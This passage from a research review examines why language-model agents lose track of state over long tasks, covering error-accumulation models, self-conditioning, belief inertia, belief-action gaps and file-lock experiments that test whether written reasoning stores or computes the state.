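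A model with two states captures the difference. At each step the agent's belief is either right or wrong. A right belief goes wrong with probability q, and a wrong belief becomes right again with probability r, perhaps because the agent lists the directory or rereads an old message. In the long run the belief must go wrong as often as it recovers. If w is the share of steps on which it is wrong, then (1 − w) × q = w × r, which gives

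w = q / (q + r)

If q is 0.01 and there is no recovery, the belief has a 37% chance of still being right after 100 steps, as in the first calculation, and that chance keeps falling. With a 0.1 chance of recovery per step, a false belief lasts ten steps on average, and the belief is wrong on about 9% of steps (0.01/0.11), however long the task runs.

| Chance of going wrong per step | Chance of recovery per step | Right at step 100 | Average number of wrong steps in 100 | Wrong at least once in 100 steps |
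|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 37% | 37 | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% | 8.4 | 63% |
| 1% | 20% | 95% | 4.6 | 63% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 95% | 4.4 | 39% |

Doubling the chance of recovery improves the long-run share as much as halving the chance of error, because the share depends only on the ratio of q to r. This helps developers, since it may be easier to make an agent check the directory more often than to make it misread fewer messages.

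The last column is the exception, because recovery does not change the chance that the agent's belief goes wrong at least once. If an agent constantly takes irreversible actions, such as sending payments, its first false belief may do the damage before it can recover. In that case, only a lower error rate or a check before each payment helps. The migration is an intermediate case because it has just one irreversible command, near the end. With recovery, the agent's belief is right at that moment about 91% of the time instead of 37%. The agent would still lose the website in about one migration out of eleven, which is a strong argument for checking once more before the deletion.

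Some wrong beliefs become correct again only by accident. In the earlier example of locked files, missing a second toggle cancels the error from missing the first. An agent that never checks and misses 1% of toggles has a 57% chance of being right about a lock after 100 toggles. Over more toggles, that chance falls toward 50%.

Some evidence suggests that agents have improved partly by recovering better from mistakes. METR's staff read failed runs from an older and a newer model for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and found the newer one much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while the older one tended to repeat the failed action. They attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and this ability to adapt. They did not separate mistakes about state from other mistakes, so the share due to state tracking is unknown.

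### Errors that lead to more errors

The two-state model assumes that past errors do not change q and r. Sinha and colleagues tested many language models on a task that requires almost nothing except tracking state, and found that this assumption is false for many of them.

The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each word in a set of common five-letter words. On every turn the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "river" stands for 40 and the total is 100, the new total is 140. The model needs no outside knowledge, and it doesn't need to plan because the words it receives determine each step. The task therefore tests only execution, which means carrying out known steps correctly and keeping the total up to date. If the total is off by 10, it stays off by 10 unless a later mistake cancels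 the first.

Sinha and colleagues first tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, giving them one word per turn and not letting them reason in writing. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

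Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. A second score shows this. It counts a turn as correct if the model adds the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake doesn't lower the score just by persisting. That left two possible explanations. A longer context might be harder to use whatever it contains, or the model might make more errors when its own earlier errors are in its context, which is called *self-conditioning*.

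To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The length of the history stayed the same, so any difference between conditions had to come from the errors in it. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which is self-conditioning. One plausible cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, so a transcript full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

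Larger models handled long tasks better, but not their own earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy dropped steadily as the share of errors rose.

Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before they answer were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with an error-free one. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, the training rewards getting the task right, which may weaken the models' tendency to continue the pattern of earlier text. Second, the harness removes earlier reasoning from the prompt, so each turn starts fairly fresh, and the reasoning they inspected did not refer back to previous answers. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not stop past errors from lowering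 its accuracy.

The Qwen3-8B model in Zhao's experiment also reasoned in writing, but it still did worse on the same steps when the input was longer. Thinking seems to protect a model more from its own past mistakes than from a long prompt.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a thinking model could add up within a single turn while being right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. All four models date from 2025 and their makers have since replaced them, so these scores are out of date. The experiment with rewritten histories remains more useful as a method, but its results also describe models of that period, and Sinha and colleagues warn that those results are not fixed properties of transformers.

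Keeping a running total is very different from migrating a database, so Sinha and colleagues also examined failed agent runs that another team had annotated. They judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. An agent may repeat a failed action because its earlier attempts are in the prompt or because it has no better idea, and the annotations don't show which.

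Two remedies gave different results. The first was self-checking, where the prompt told the model to verify its previous total on every turn and recalculate it if necessary. This was meant to raise r, but it mostly did not help much. Gemma 3 models became more accurate in the early turns, but the checks used up so much of the context that accuracy later collapsed more sharply than it did without them. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, because they overthought the check and sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing it. An agent that looks at the actual directory has an advantage over these models because it gets new information from outside its own reasoning.

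The second remedy was to keep only the most recent turns in the prompt. When Sinha and colleagues tried this, Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer the fewer turns they kept. With most of the old mistakes gone, the model had less to imitate. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total and the next word. In the migration, removing old turns would delete the only line showing that the website now depends on customers_tmp, and the agent would lose that fact unless it had first saved it in a written state record.

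## Whether agents lose track before they act wrongly

To tell whether agents make mistakes because they lose track of the state or because they don't use information they have, researchers have to measure what an agent believes just before its mistake. Several teams tried this in 2026 and got different answers, largely because they used different tasks and measured beliefs in different places.

### A written record that fails before the action

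*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for the lost-state view. Song and Cai built three simulated environments in which a program tracks the true state at every step. In StatefulPuzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers. In GraphNav, it finds a route past locked doors using keys and switches. In ToolDAG, it calls software tools that need the outputs of other tools.

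The experiments varied the *state size*, the number of things the agent has to track together, and the *state dependency*, the number of conditions that link each action to the current state. The main experiment used StatefulPuzzle and tested all 16 combinations of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 40) and four levels of dependency, with 100 runs of up to 40 steps for each. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, succeeded in every run at size 5. At size 10 its success rate fell as dependency rose, and at sizes 20 and 40 it never succeeded.

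The agent used three model calls per step. A planner read a structured description of the state and chose an action, then an updater revised the description to fit the new observation. A third call judged whether the action was valid but could not change anything. Because the description had a fixed format, Song and Cai could compare it with the true state at every step. They counted the description as having failed once its agreement with the true state, averaged over a window of recent steps, dropped below one half, and the agent's actions as having failed at the first one that broke the rules.

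Near the point where success collapsed, the agent's record of the state failed before its actions did in 71% to 78% of the analysed runs, depending on the model and the environment. Both failed at the same step in 22% to 26% of runs, and the action failed first in at most 3%. The record failed a median of two steps before the action. For Haiku in StatefulPuzzle, the record was on average 84% accurate three steps before the first invalid action, 68% two steps before, 51% one step before and 39% at the action itself.

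These figures describe a written state record, not the model's activations. The planner chose its actions from that record, so errors in the record would tend to produce invalid actions even when the planning was sensible. The finding applies best to other agents that plan from such a record. A coding agent that keeps its whole conversation in the prompt could still find the right fact there after forming a wrong belief.

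Song and Cai also counted only runs in which both failures occurred, between 61 and 88 for each pairing of model and environment. This excludes the runs that the unused-information view predicts, in which the agent breaks a rule while its record stays mostly accurate. It also excludes runs in which the record fails but every action remains valid. The database migration would be one of these, since a database's rules allow an agent to delete a table that a website depends on.

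Agents often seem to take valid actions based on a wrong state. In a follow-up, Song and Cai (2026, *World Model Science*) scored each action as valid (1) or invalid (0) and subtracted the accuracy of the state implied by the agent's log. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, the average difference reached 0.857 when agents drew intermediate conclusions. This means at least 85.7% of those actions were valid, while the implied state was at most 14.3% accurate on average.

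The threshold of one half has the opposite effect, because it can hide lost state. One wrong entry about a locked door can cause an invalid move while the other nineteen entries are right. Song and Cai's method would then date the failure of the action before the failure of the record, even though the wrong entry caused the invalid move.

Even if agents always lost track before they acted wrongly, that would not show that losing track caused the wrong action. A task that is too large for a model might impair its record-keeping and its planning separately, with the record-keeping errors appearing first. A better test would be to correct the record partway through a run and see whether the agent recovers.

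### Whether a sudden drop rules out accumulating errors

Song and Cai also infer the cause of the collapse from its shape. They argue that accumulating errors would make success decline gradually as tasks get harder, while a sudden drop suggests a limit on how much state the agent can maintain. They counted a drop as sudden only if they had evidence that success fell by more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring settings.

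Independent errors can easily cause a drop that large. Over 40 steps, a fall in per-step accuracy from 99% to 95% cuts the success rate from 67% to 13%. The size of the drop depends heavily on how quickly errors become more common as the state grows, and the main experiment doubled the state size each time. Suppose the agent makes an error on 1% of steps at size 10. If the error rate doubles to 2% at size 20, success falls from 67% to 45%, too small a drop to pass the test. If the error rate quadruples to 4%, success falls to 20%, a drop of 47 points. The collapse is therefore some evidence that the error rate grows faster than the state size, but it does not show that the agent has hit a capacity limit.

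The choice of environment may also have contributed to the sharp collapse. Song and Cai picked StatefulPuzzle for the main experiment partly because success had dropped by at least 20 points between neighbouring settings in a pilot. The pilot varied dependency, while the main collapse came from state size, so the choice is less circular than it may seem. Success also declined sharply in the other two environments. Song and Cai use "phase transition" only to describe the results on their grid of settings, and don't claim that agents have phases in the physicist's sense.

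The paper reports that stronger models collapse later, but its estimates fit this poorly. Llama 3 70B collapsed at a state size of about 10, Haiku 4.5 at 14, GPT-4o at 16 and GPT-4o mini at 19. GPT-4o mini is a smaller version of GPT-4o yet collapsed later, so something other than general ability must matter. One possible factor is how well each model handles the required record format. All four models are well behind the current frontier.

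Song and Cai's follow-up gives better evidence that errors are not independent. In simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, errors clustered in consecutive runs more than independent errors would. A Markov model, in which the chance of an error depends on the current condition, explained part of this pattern. The two-state model, in which a belief goes wrong and later recovers, is a simple model of this kind. False beliefs that last for several steps would produce such clustering, but so would a hard stretch of the task.

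### Agents that overlook what they have just seen

An agent can form a false belief in a single step. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* describes agents that think a failed command succeeded and agents that do not notice a change on the screen, and in both cases their next commands go to the wrong target.

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored what it had just observed. In a typical failure, the agent sees a knife on the counter and then reasons that it still has to find a knife. The agents did household tasks in ALFWorld. Some had learned by imitating expert runs and others by reinforcement learning.

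To measure a belief, they added a yes-or-no question to the agent's history, such as whether the key is in the box, and compared the scores that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. Some questions invite a "yes" whatever the facts, so they subtracted the difference that the model showed with no history at all:

belief = [score(yes) − score(no)] with the history − [score(yes) − score(no)] without it

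They reversed the sign when the true answer was "no", so a positive number always meant a correct belief. As a check, they compared the probed answers with the agents' next written thoughts. The two agreed in 96% of cases where the thought implied "no" and 92% where it implied "yes".

Before the agent acted, the belief was near zero, meaning the agent had no strong opinion. After it acted but before it saw the result, the belief became strongly wrong. Seeing the result improved the belief slightly, but on average it was still wrong. The agent had formed an expectation about what its action would do, and the observation did not correct it. Wang and colleagues call this *belief inertia*.

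They then added a description of the true state to the prompt. The agents' beliefs became correct, and both kinds of agent completed more of the tasks. This is stronger evidence than Song and Cai's ordering because the team changed the agents' beliefs and saw their performance change. But the description also repeated the neglected fact at the very end of the prompt, so it may have worked partly by reminding the model of something it could already have used.

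When Wang and colleagues cut the history to the last two turns, leaving the important observation easy to see, 95% of the cases still showed belief inertia, so a crowded prompt was not the main cause. This is worrying for the migration agent, whose prompt is far longer.

The 100 cases cannot show how often agents fail in this way, because the team selected cases in which the agent had ignored an observation. The trained agents were also small, with 1.7 or 3 billion parameters. On the same benchmark, Song and Cai found that wrong beliefs were shallow and that agents often recovered from them. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues looked at the step right after an observation the agent had missed, while Song and Cai followed whole runs, in which an agent has later chances to notice what it missed.

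As a remedy, Wang and colleagues have the agent write down what it expects, compare this with what it sees and then rewrite its belief. On unfamiliar household tasks, this raised the success rate from 70.8% to 79.1% for a 3-billion-parameter agent trained with reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek V3.2, a far larger model that they prompted without further training, the rate rose from 47.6% to 49.8%, or about three more tasks out of 134. Telling DeepSeek to reflect several times used more tokens but gave only 46.3%, so the gain does not seem to come just from writing more.

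### Knowing the state and still choosing badly

An agent can miss its goal while acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues adapted that study's setup to look for cases where an agent has good information but acts poorly. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move around a 9-by-9 grid, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

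Probes on the model's activations gave an estimated belief, which is a probability for each possible state. Okcu and colleagues then inferred how much the model valued each state from the moves it chose, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The *belief-action gap* is the expected value that the model gives up by making its actual move instead of the best single move under its own belief:

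R = maxₐ E_b[V(s, a)] − E_b[V(s, a*)]

Here b is the estimated belief, V(s, a) is the inferred value of the state that move a leads to from state s, and a* is the move the model made. Suppose the probes assign probability 0.8 to the agent being in cell X and 0.2 to it being in cell Y, and the values are as follows.

| Move | Value from X | Value from Y | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 |
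| Right | 2 | 4 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 |

If the model moves right, the gap is 4.2 − 2.4 = 1.8. If it moves up, the gap is zero, even if it is actually in cell Y, where up is the wrong way. The measure can therefore separate the two views in principle, since the gap is small when an agent acts sensibly on a false belief and large when it ignores a correct one.

For comparison, the team also had the model choose a move straight from the prompt, without reasoning. Reasoning made the moves fit the estimated beliefs better, cutting the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, but the decoded state became less precise. On states outside its training data, the probe identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% of the time after it.

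The fall in precision probably does not mean the model forgot where it was. The probes read only the last three tokens before the move, and the model could still consult the whole grid in the prompt. The size of the gap is also uncertain. The inferred values predicted 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while random guessing among four moves would get 25%. Okcu and colleagues fitted the two sets of values separately, so a difference in scale could account for some of the change, but the gap fell at every setting of the scaling parameter they tried.

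A second measurement does not use the inferred values. The team stopped the model at many points in its reasoning, forced it to name a move and asked it about six facts: whether there was a wall on each of its four sides, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times. Only 14 of those changes (2.1%) coincided with a change in whether any of the six answers was correct. In 161 cases the model switched from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of these it had all six facts right throughout. The team also examined three decisions in which the model walked into a wall, and each time the model correctly reported that the way was blocked.

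The six facts leave out a lot, however. A model can know every wall around it and still make the planning mistake of misjudging which corridor leads to the key. The answers were also somewhat related to later errors. Adding them to a predictor of whether the model was about to abandon a best move raised the predictor's score from 0.273 to 0.334, on a scale where random ranking gets 0.066 and perfect prediction gets 1.

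The experiment's biggest limitation as evidence about long tasks is that the model hardly had to track state. At every step, it saw the full current grid and whether it had the key, but none of its earlier moves. The experiment is good evidence that a model can choose badly with the facts in front of it. But we can't infer much about how often this happens in a long migration, because the agent had almost no opportunity to lose track.

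### Editing the text and editing the activations

Okcu and colleagues also tested what controls the model's choice of move. They took the prompt from one decision and attached part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move from the attached reasoning, depending on how much was attached, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made from the prompt.

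Adding a single sentence to the model's reasoning was often enough to change its move. The team interrupted the reasoning and inserted a remark that, on a second look, the model's second choice was the correct move. When the model had given less than 70% probability to the move it would otherwise have made, it switched every time. When it had given that move 95% or more, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

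Edits to the activations had much less effect. The team edited them at the last 12 or so reasoning tokens, where a probe could estimate fairly accurately how decided the model was. Pushing those activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no better than pushing them in a random direction. Replacing the activations across all of these tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

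This result is encouraging for people who monitor reasoning text, because the text clearly affected what the model did. But the comparison is uneven, because the added sentence named the answer outright, while the activation edits changed a few tokens and left the earlier reasoning in place for the model to read. Okcu and colleagues also had no activation edit that they knew would work on this model, so they may have edited the wrong thing. Finally, the added sentence changed a recommendation rather than a fact about the grid. It therefore shows that a model can follow its written reasoning into a bad move, but not that a false belief about the state caused the move.

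### When the state is hidden

Games with hidden information require more inference than a visible grid. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b on repeated two-player games, on a simplified poker, and on a word game in which one player, unknown to the others, lacks the secret word. In the repeated games, the opponent chose between two actions with fixed probabilities that the model had to infer from earlier rounds. The prompt listed the payoffs and the history, and the model had to answer with one letter and no explanation.

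Probes recovered the hidden facts more accurately than the models' own statements in four of five comparisons. In about 95% of the repeated games, choosing the best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's actual play. Llama closed 34.4% of the gap between random and perfect play, and acting on its decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

These numbers probably overstate what the models "knew". Sobotka and colleagues trained each probe to predict the truth, so it extracts the most predictive information it can, whether or not the model treats that information as a belief. The opponent's strategy is also close to a simple count of past moves, and a linear formula applied to the raw history estimated it almost as well as the probe did, so the probe may have done some of the counting itself. But the models also fell short of the best reply to the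 beliefs they stated in words, and that result doesn't depend on a probe.

Part of the shortfall came from Llama's preference for the letter A and had little to do with strategy. Llama often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labeled A, but much less when it was labeled B. After the team swapped the labels, the preference stayed with the letter A. A habit of answering with a certain letter can therefore make a model look as though it is ignoring its beliefs.

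Sobotka and colleagues also found weak tracking in the same experiments. They compared each change in the models' beliefs with the change Bayes' rule required, given the opponent's latest move. In the repeated games, the correlation for decoded beliefs about the opponent's type fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. Llama increasingly underreacted to new evidence. This resembles belief inertia, and it happened even though the prompt was short and still contained the full history.

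Changing the beliefs had mixed effects. Pushing the activations towards a different opponent strategy moved play in the expected direction in around 70% of the repeated games, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed play a lot but did not reliably increase the payoff. Supplying the true state did help in ALFWorld, probably because an agent that learns where the knife is has an obvious next step, while a player who learns the opponent's probabilities still has to calculate the best reply.

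Newer models do better in the simplest games. In 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games, GPT-5.4 mini would have earned a higher payoff by playing the best reply to its own stated belief. The increase from adding a single action suggests that the difficulty lies in working out what to do.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) found a similar problem in larger models on a longer task. Each model ordered stock for an electronics importer over 26 weeks while six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and customer demand, changed. Every week, the model saw noisy signs of these conditions and had to write down what it believed before ordering. Deb and Krishnan scored costs on a scale where 0 matches a simple ordering rule that ignores the signs and 1 matches a statistical policy that sees the same signs as the model.

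Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. Two of the four did worse than the rule that ignored the signs, even though they identified problems slightly faster than the other two. In the scenarios with long port congestion, the importer still ended 34% to 43% of the correctly diagnosed weeks out of stock.

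That last figure partly reflects bad luck, since the easiest weeks to diagnose are also the hardest to get through. The two lowest-scoring models ran out of stock least often in those weeks, but from their records, they seem to have paid more for protection than it was worth. They used the information but weighed the costs badly, so "unused information" is too narrow a name for this kind of failure.

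*STOCKTAKE* is the strongest evidence here that recent models can follow a changing state and still perform poorly, but its design makes tracking easier than in many agent tasks. The model gets new signs of the hidden conditions every week, and it must state its belief about them. By contrast, the migration agent sees the crucial line once, and nobody asks it what customers_tmp is now for.

### What each design can detect

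| Study | Failures it can detect | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Song and Cai, simulated environments | A written record that goes wrong before an invalid action | Valid but harmful actions, and invalid actions by an agent whose record stays accurate |
| Wang and colleagues, household tasks | An observation that does not correct a false belief | Bad choices by an agent that has taken in the observation |
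| Okcu and colleagues, visible grid | A poor move when the facts are available | Gradual loss of state over a long run |
| Sobotka and colleagues, strategic games | Play that falls short of decoded or stated beliefs | Loss of a fact that appeared once, many steps earlier |
| Deb and Krishnan, stock ordering | Costly decisions after a correct written diagnosis | Tracking failures that appear only when nobody asks for the belief |

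Both kinds of failure clearly occur, but none of these studies measures what share of failed long tasks each kind accounts for. To measure this, researchers would change facts partway through the task without requiring the agent to keep a record. Just before each consequential action, they would copy the run and ask the copy about the relevant fact, so that the question could not influence the original. They would count every failed run, then repeat each one with the correct fact supplied.

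If the copy said that customers_tmp was still a temporary table, and the agent left the table alone once it had the correct fact, that would be good evidence of lost state. A correct answer from the copy would be harder to interpret, since the copy might find the line about the website only because someone asked. Okcu and colleagues warn that their own questions can bring out information that the model did not use in its original decision.

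## Whether written reasoning stores the state or works it out

An agent may count the toggles of beta.log in writing before it moves the file. It may need the text to work out the answer, or it may already have the answer and write the text only as a reminder. A monitor can rely on seeing the text only in the first case.

Mouseli and Moayedi designed the file-lock task to test whether written reasoning stores the state or works it out. In the grid world, adding a sentence to the reasoning often changed the model's move, but the model could see the whole grid at every step. In the file-lock task, it has to reconstruct the current locks from a list of past events.

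### The file-lock experiment

The full task adds report.txt to the three log files, and the agent must leave it locked at the end. The agent has at most eight turns and gives one command per turn. The job toggles a random lock after the second, fourth and sixth commands. An attempt to move a locked file fails, so it does no damage, but it still counts as breaking the rule.

The experiment used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Both can either reason before replying or answer directly, so Mouseli and Moayedi could switch reasoning off without changing the model. With reasoning on, they also varied whether the prompt kept only the command from each earlier reply, the whole visible reply, or the reply and its reasoning. Every version of the prompt contained all past commands and announcements, so the agent always had the information it needed to work out the state of the locks.

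Their main measure is the violation rate:

V = (commands aimed at a locked file) / (all attempts to move or delete a file still in the log directory)

| Reasoning before each command | Kept from earlier replies | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B, sixteen turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Yes | Commands | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Yes | Visible replies | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
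| Yes | Visible replies and reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

The effect of generating reasoning is the difference between the first two rows, which for Qwen3-8B is 22.8 − 1.9 = 20.9 percentage points. The effect of retaining that reasoning is the difference between the second and last rows, which is only 1.9 − 1.4 = 0.5 points and could easily be zero. An agent that kept none of its reasoning after each turn was therefore almost as safe as one that kept all of it. Generating reasoning also has the larger effect for Qwen3.5-9B, though it is less certain how small the effect of retention is.

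Qwen3-8B completed the whole task in 74% to 76% of episodes with reasoning and in 44% without it, so the reasoning agents did not avoid violations by doing less. Without reasoning, it checked locks about twice as often, so its failures weren't caused by too little checking. Reasoning helped at every size of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The gap between agents with and without reasoning was smaller at 14 billion (11.5 points) than at 8 billion (20.5 points), and the models gradually improved without reasoning as they grew. This experiment can't show how much of the gap would remain in a frontier model.

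Earlier reasoning served as memory to some extent. When Qwen3-8B could see its earlier reasoning, it wrote about 3,600 characters of new reasoning per turn instead of 8,300, with no loss of safety. In episodes with sixteen turns and seven toggles, keeping the earlier reasoning also lowered the violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. Keeping only the visible replies did not help in those episodes, so the benefit came from the full reasoning.

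Keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt helped most when the agent could not reason at the time of the decision. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions from each model and asked for the next command without letting the model reason first. Qwen3-8B produced 5.25 violations per 100 decisions with only past commands in the prompt and 1.25 with all its earlier reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 9.75 to 1.25, but some of the drop came from caution. Qwen3.5-9B safely moved 24 log files when it relied on earlier reasoning, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh without seeing any earlier reasoning.

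### Notes that a later event made false

Mouseli and Moayedi tested what happens when the state changes after the agent has written a note. They found 75 points at which Qwen3-8B's latest note on a log file correctly described it as unlocked, and made two versions of each history. The versions were identical except that in one, the job had just toggled the file again, which locked it. The table shows how many times out of 75 the agent then moved the file in each version.

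| | No new toggle, file unlocked | New toggle, file locked |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, no notes | 10 | 10 |
| No reasoning, with notes | 36 | 31 |
| Reasoning, no notes | 36 | 19 |
| Reasoning, with notes | 52 | 21 |

Among agents that did not reason, the notes raised the number of unsafe moves from 10 to 31. Without notes, the agent moved the file ten times when the job had just locked it and ten times when it had not, so it wasn't responding to the toggle either. The notes made the agent more likely to move the file, which was right while they were true, but it hardly adjusted when they became false. The migration agent's early note that customers_tmp is a temporary copy is of the same kind.

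Notes could also help keep Qwen3-8B from trying to move a locked file. At another 75 points, the latest note correctly described the file as locked. With those notes in the prompt and no new toggle, the model tried to move the file 3 times instead of 19.

Reasoning made the agent respond more to the new event. Mouseli and Moayedi pooled both sets of cases and scored how far the toggle shifted the agent's moves in the right direction. A score of 1 means the toggle always shifted the move correctly, and 0 means no net response. Reasoning raised the score from 0.07 to 0.33 for Qwen3-8B with notes, and from 0.11 to 0.31 for Qwen3.5-9B. When the toggle locked the file, Qwen3.5-9B made 17 unsafe moves without reasoning and one with it, and in 36 of the 75 cases the reasoning agent checked the lock first.

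Even with reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 21 cases. One author read all 21 and found that the job had toggled the same file earlier in each history. In 11 of them, the model wrote that the file had been toggled "again" but still concluded that it was unlocked. The researchers then numbered the announcements, for instance as the event after command 4, and told the model that each one was a separate event. In a new run of both wordings, unsafe moves fell from 26 without the labels to 13 with them. The labels had no clear effect on the agent that did not reason. This suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was in telling similar events apart.

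In this test, the researchers had added most of the new toggles to saved histories themselves. The results were similar in the 23 Qwen3-8B cases where the toggle had really occurred, but that is a small sample.

### What the reasoning has to contain

Reasoning also gives the model more tokens to compute with, which might help regardless of what they say. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi replaced the reasoning in 400 saved prompts per model with different text.

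| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B, violations / attempts | Rate | Qwen3.5-9B, violations / attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 / 43 | 49% | 21 / 52 | 40% |
| As many dots as the reasoning had tokens | 27 / 58 | 47% | 21 / 53 | 40% |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 23 / 28 | 82% | 10 / 25 | 40% |
| Correct table of every lock and location | 32 / 101 | 32% | 20 / 128 | 16% |
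| The model's own reasoning | 3 / 52 | 6% | 2 / 46 | 4% |

The dots made almost no difference, so extra tokens alone don't explain the benefit. Fluent reasoning about another episode didn't lower the rate either. The table of locks gave Qwen3-8B the exact answer it would otherwise have had to work out, yet the model still aimed nearly a third of its attempts at locked files. It also checked locks only 18 times instead of 155 and attempted more than twice as many moves. It broke the rule more times in total than it did with no help.

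A correct table of the locks did not replace the model's own reasoning, so the reasoning must have done more than work out the locks. Most likely, it also applied the rule, going from "gamma.log is locked" to "so leave it alone". The agents' old notes support this. When Qwen3.5-9B answered directly, sentences from its notes that only gave a lock value reduced violations from 9.75 to 6 per 100 decisions. Sentences that combined a lock with an action, such as a plan to move the file, reduced them to 2.

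Mouseli and Moayedi next tested whether the model follows its reasoning or the history when the two conflict. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start, had the model reason about each, and then swapped the reasoning. When each history kept its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked one. When the locked history came with the reasoning from the unlocked one, the model moved the locked file in 43 pairs. Switching the history but keeping the same reasoning affected whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs. Qwen3.5-9B behaved the same way.

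In those pairs the lock never changed, so the model only had to find its state in the opening list. A second set of pairs included one toggle. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B relied on the outdated opening value, moving the file in 17 of 122 pairs when it was locked and in 4 when it was unlocked. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked file in 37. When given reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 39 pairs, so it followed the supplied text even when that text had to account for a change.

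Qwen3.5-9B gave a weaker result on these pairs. With reasoning, it moved the locked file 7 times out of 303, down from 98, but it moved the unlocked file only 12 times. The counts still matched whichever reasoning it received, but it made so few moves in either version that swapping the reasoning could change the counts only slightly.

A smaller edit had much less effect. When the researchers reversed only the explicit statements about the file's lock in the pairs without a toggle, and left the rest of the reasoning in place, this changed whether the model moved the file in just one pair. In one edited example, the text listed alpha.log as unlocked but still concluded that the model should not touch it, and the model left it alone. The command seems to depend more on the plan at the end of the reasoning than on the individual facts before it.

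### Correct answers and wrong moves

An overseer could try asking the agent about the state instead of relying on its written reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this by adding a question about whether a file was locked and comparing the model's scores for "locked" and "unlocked". They reported the probability that a locked file gets a higher "locked" score than an unlocked one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

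Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 on files that the job had not toggled since their lock value last appeared in the prompt. It scored 0.28 on files whose written value was outdated because of a later toggle. This is well below chance, which means it tended to repeat the outdated value. Reasoning raised the second score to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 on files with outdated values, with or without reasoning, but on the same 400 prompts reasoning cut its violation rate from 40% to 4%. Someone who only asked Qwen3.5-9B about those files would have missed this improvement.

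In the original episodes without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule on log files 112 times, but rarely because it had lost track of the toggles. In 106 of these cases, the last lock value in the prompt was "locked" and no toggle had followed, a situation in which its answers were nearly perfect. These failures fit the unused-information view much better than the lost-state view. However, they began only after the first toggle, so the toggles may have disrupted the model's use of facts that had not changed, though nobody has tested this yet.

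The answer and the command also appear to depend on different parts of the computation. The researchers ran the model on two prompts that differed only in one file's lock, then copied some of the activations from the locked run into the unlocked one. For an output x, they measured how much of the difference this restored:

R = (x_patched − x_unlocked) / (x_locked − x_unlocked)

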